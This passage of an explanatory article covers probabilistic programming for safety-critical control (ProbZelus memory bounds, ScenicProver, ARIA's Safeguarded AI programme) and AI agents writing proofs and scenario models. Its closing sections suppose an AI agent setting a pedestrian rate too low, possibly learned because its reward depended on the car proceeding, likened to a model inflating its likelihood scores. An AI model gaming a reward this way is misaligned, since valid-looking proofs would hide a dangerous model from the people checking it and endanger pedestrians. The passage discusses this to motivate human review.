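An aircraft's control software must respond on time throughout a flight and must not run out of memory. Engineers write this software in synchronous languages such as Lustre and SCADE, whose programs process streams of inputs in regular steps. The languages' designers left out features so that compilers can guarantee that a program runs within fixed limits on time and memory and never deadlocks.

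*Reactive Probabilistic Programming* (Baudart, Mandel and colleagues, 2019) introduces ProbZelus, which adds random choices and inference to Zelus, a language similar to Lustre. A ProbZelus controller can use the posterior at each step to choose a command, and the model can use that command to predict the next step. For example, a robot can estimate its position from an accelerometer and occasional GPS readings, then steer towards a target.

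Some models of this kind need very little memory. Suppose the robot's position has a bell-shaped distribution with variance 4, and a position reading has an error with the same variance. The best estimate is halfway between the predicted and measured positions, with variance 2. If the robot's next movement adds 2, the variance returns to 4. The program only has to store a mean and a variance, however long the robot runs.

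ProbZelus uses an algorithm called delayed sampling, which computes with exact formulas where it can and draws random samples where it can't. Earlier versions kept every past position, so their memory use grew throughout the run. Baudart and colleagues changed the algorithm to delete a position once nothing the program still needs depends on it. Memory use then stayed constant in the robot example.

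Other programs can need more and more memory. If a program keeps querying the robot's starting position, the algorithm may have to keep all the positions in between, because they connect the latest reading to the starting point. *Statically Bounded-Memory Delayed Sampling for Probabilistic Streams* (2021) identifies two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for bounded memory, and presents a check that an engineer can apply before running the program. *Verifying Performance Properties of Probabilistic Inference* (2023) leaves open how to extend the bounded-memory guarantee to a newer method called semi-symbolic inference.

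Compilers for synchronous languages also reorder equations, which could change what a program means if its meaning depended on their order. *Density-Based Semantics for Reactive Probabilistic Programming* (2023) gives ProbZelus a semantics that doesn't depend on the order, and proves that this semantics agrees with the original one.

A program with bounded memory can't store the unlimited number of objects that an open universe allows. An engineer would have to set a maximum number of objects and account for the worlds that exceed it. If those worlds had a posterior probability of at most 0.00001, the upper bound would rise from 0.00008 to 0.00009, which is still below the threshold. Bounding memory also doesn't limit the error when the algorithm has to use random samples.

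### No certified component reported

None of the papers on Scenic, ScenicProver and ProbZelus reports a probabilistic-programming component that has been certified under a safety standard. ProbZelus belongs to the same family of languages as SCADE, which engineers routinely use for fly-by-wire and engine-control software, but certification of software written in SCADE does not carry over to software written in ProbZelus. The ScenicProver paper mentions the aircraft software standard DO-178C as a setting in which engineers use assurance cases. It describes both of its case studies as simplified and leaves a larger industrial one to future work.

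### ARIA's change of direction

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, supports some of the work on these languages. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to build tools for mathematical modelling and verification. According to ARIA's list of theory projects, Sam Staton leads one on probability theory and AI safety, while Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard are developing types for analysing probabilistic programs. A project led by Ohad Kammar on the programme's core mathematical representation has closed. Staton and Kammar both helped develop the semantics of languages like Church.

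The programme originally aimed "to develop the safety standards we need for transformational AI", according to an earlier version of ARIA's page. Specialised AI systems would work with formal models of the world, and teams would demonstrate the results in areas such as energy and supply chains. Late in 2025, ARIA shifted its efforts from the specialised AI systems to the tools. It later dropped a planned second funding call for applications in the physical world and chose cybersecurity as the main area for demonstrations. It is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million.

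Nora Ammann, the programme's director, explains the change in the May 2026 thesis *Safeguarded AI*. Frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for training specialised models to tool development. International agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" had also become less likely. The programme now aims to build open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce formally verified software, hardware designs and models.

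The plans for the tools still include probabilistic models. Ammann wants the modelling language to represent both ordinary probabilities and uncertainty to which nobody can assign a probability. This would suit the crossing, where the engineer has a probability under the model but only a worst-case assumption if the model is wrong. But cybersecurity gives the programme less practice in dealing with models that might be wrong, because engineers can inspect a program's source code completely when they prove something about it, whereas they have to compare a model of a street with the street itself.

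### Who writes the models and who checks them

AI systems already write some of the proofs. Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for the emergency brake by hand, which took a long time. For a drone example of similar complexity, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote the proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver used the engineer's contracts to generate the statements to prove, and Lean checked the proofs. An incorrect proof would therefore fail the check, and the AI system could not prove an easier statement instead.

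AI systems also write scenarios. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) describes how a language model turns crash reports into Scenic programs, each of which can generate many variations of the crash. A checker can confirm that a program follows the rules of the language, but someone still has to compare the program with the crash report and check whether its parameter ranges match real traffic.

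No proof checker can make that comparison. Suppose the right bounds for the crossing are 0.0002 to 0.0008, which would stop the car. If an AI agent set the rate of pedestrians ten times too low, the bounds would fall to about 0.00002 to 0.00008 and the car would proceed. The program would still be proper and every proof valid. The agent might make this mistake by accident. It might also learn to make it if its reward depended on how often the car proceeded, much as a language model learned to inflate its likelihood scores.

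Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, and wants new tools to help people examine them. These could, for example, find edge cases and hidden assumptions, or warn when incoming observations don't fit the model. For the crossing, people would have to approve the threshold of 1 in 10,000, the rate of pedestrians, the camera's detection rate and the assumption that pedestrians behave independently. They would also need observations of real crossings, and someone other than the agent that wrote the model should choose where and when to collect them.
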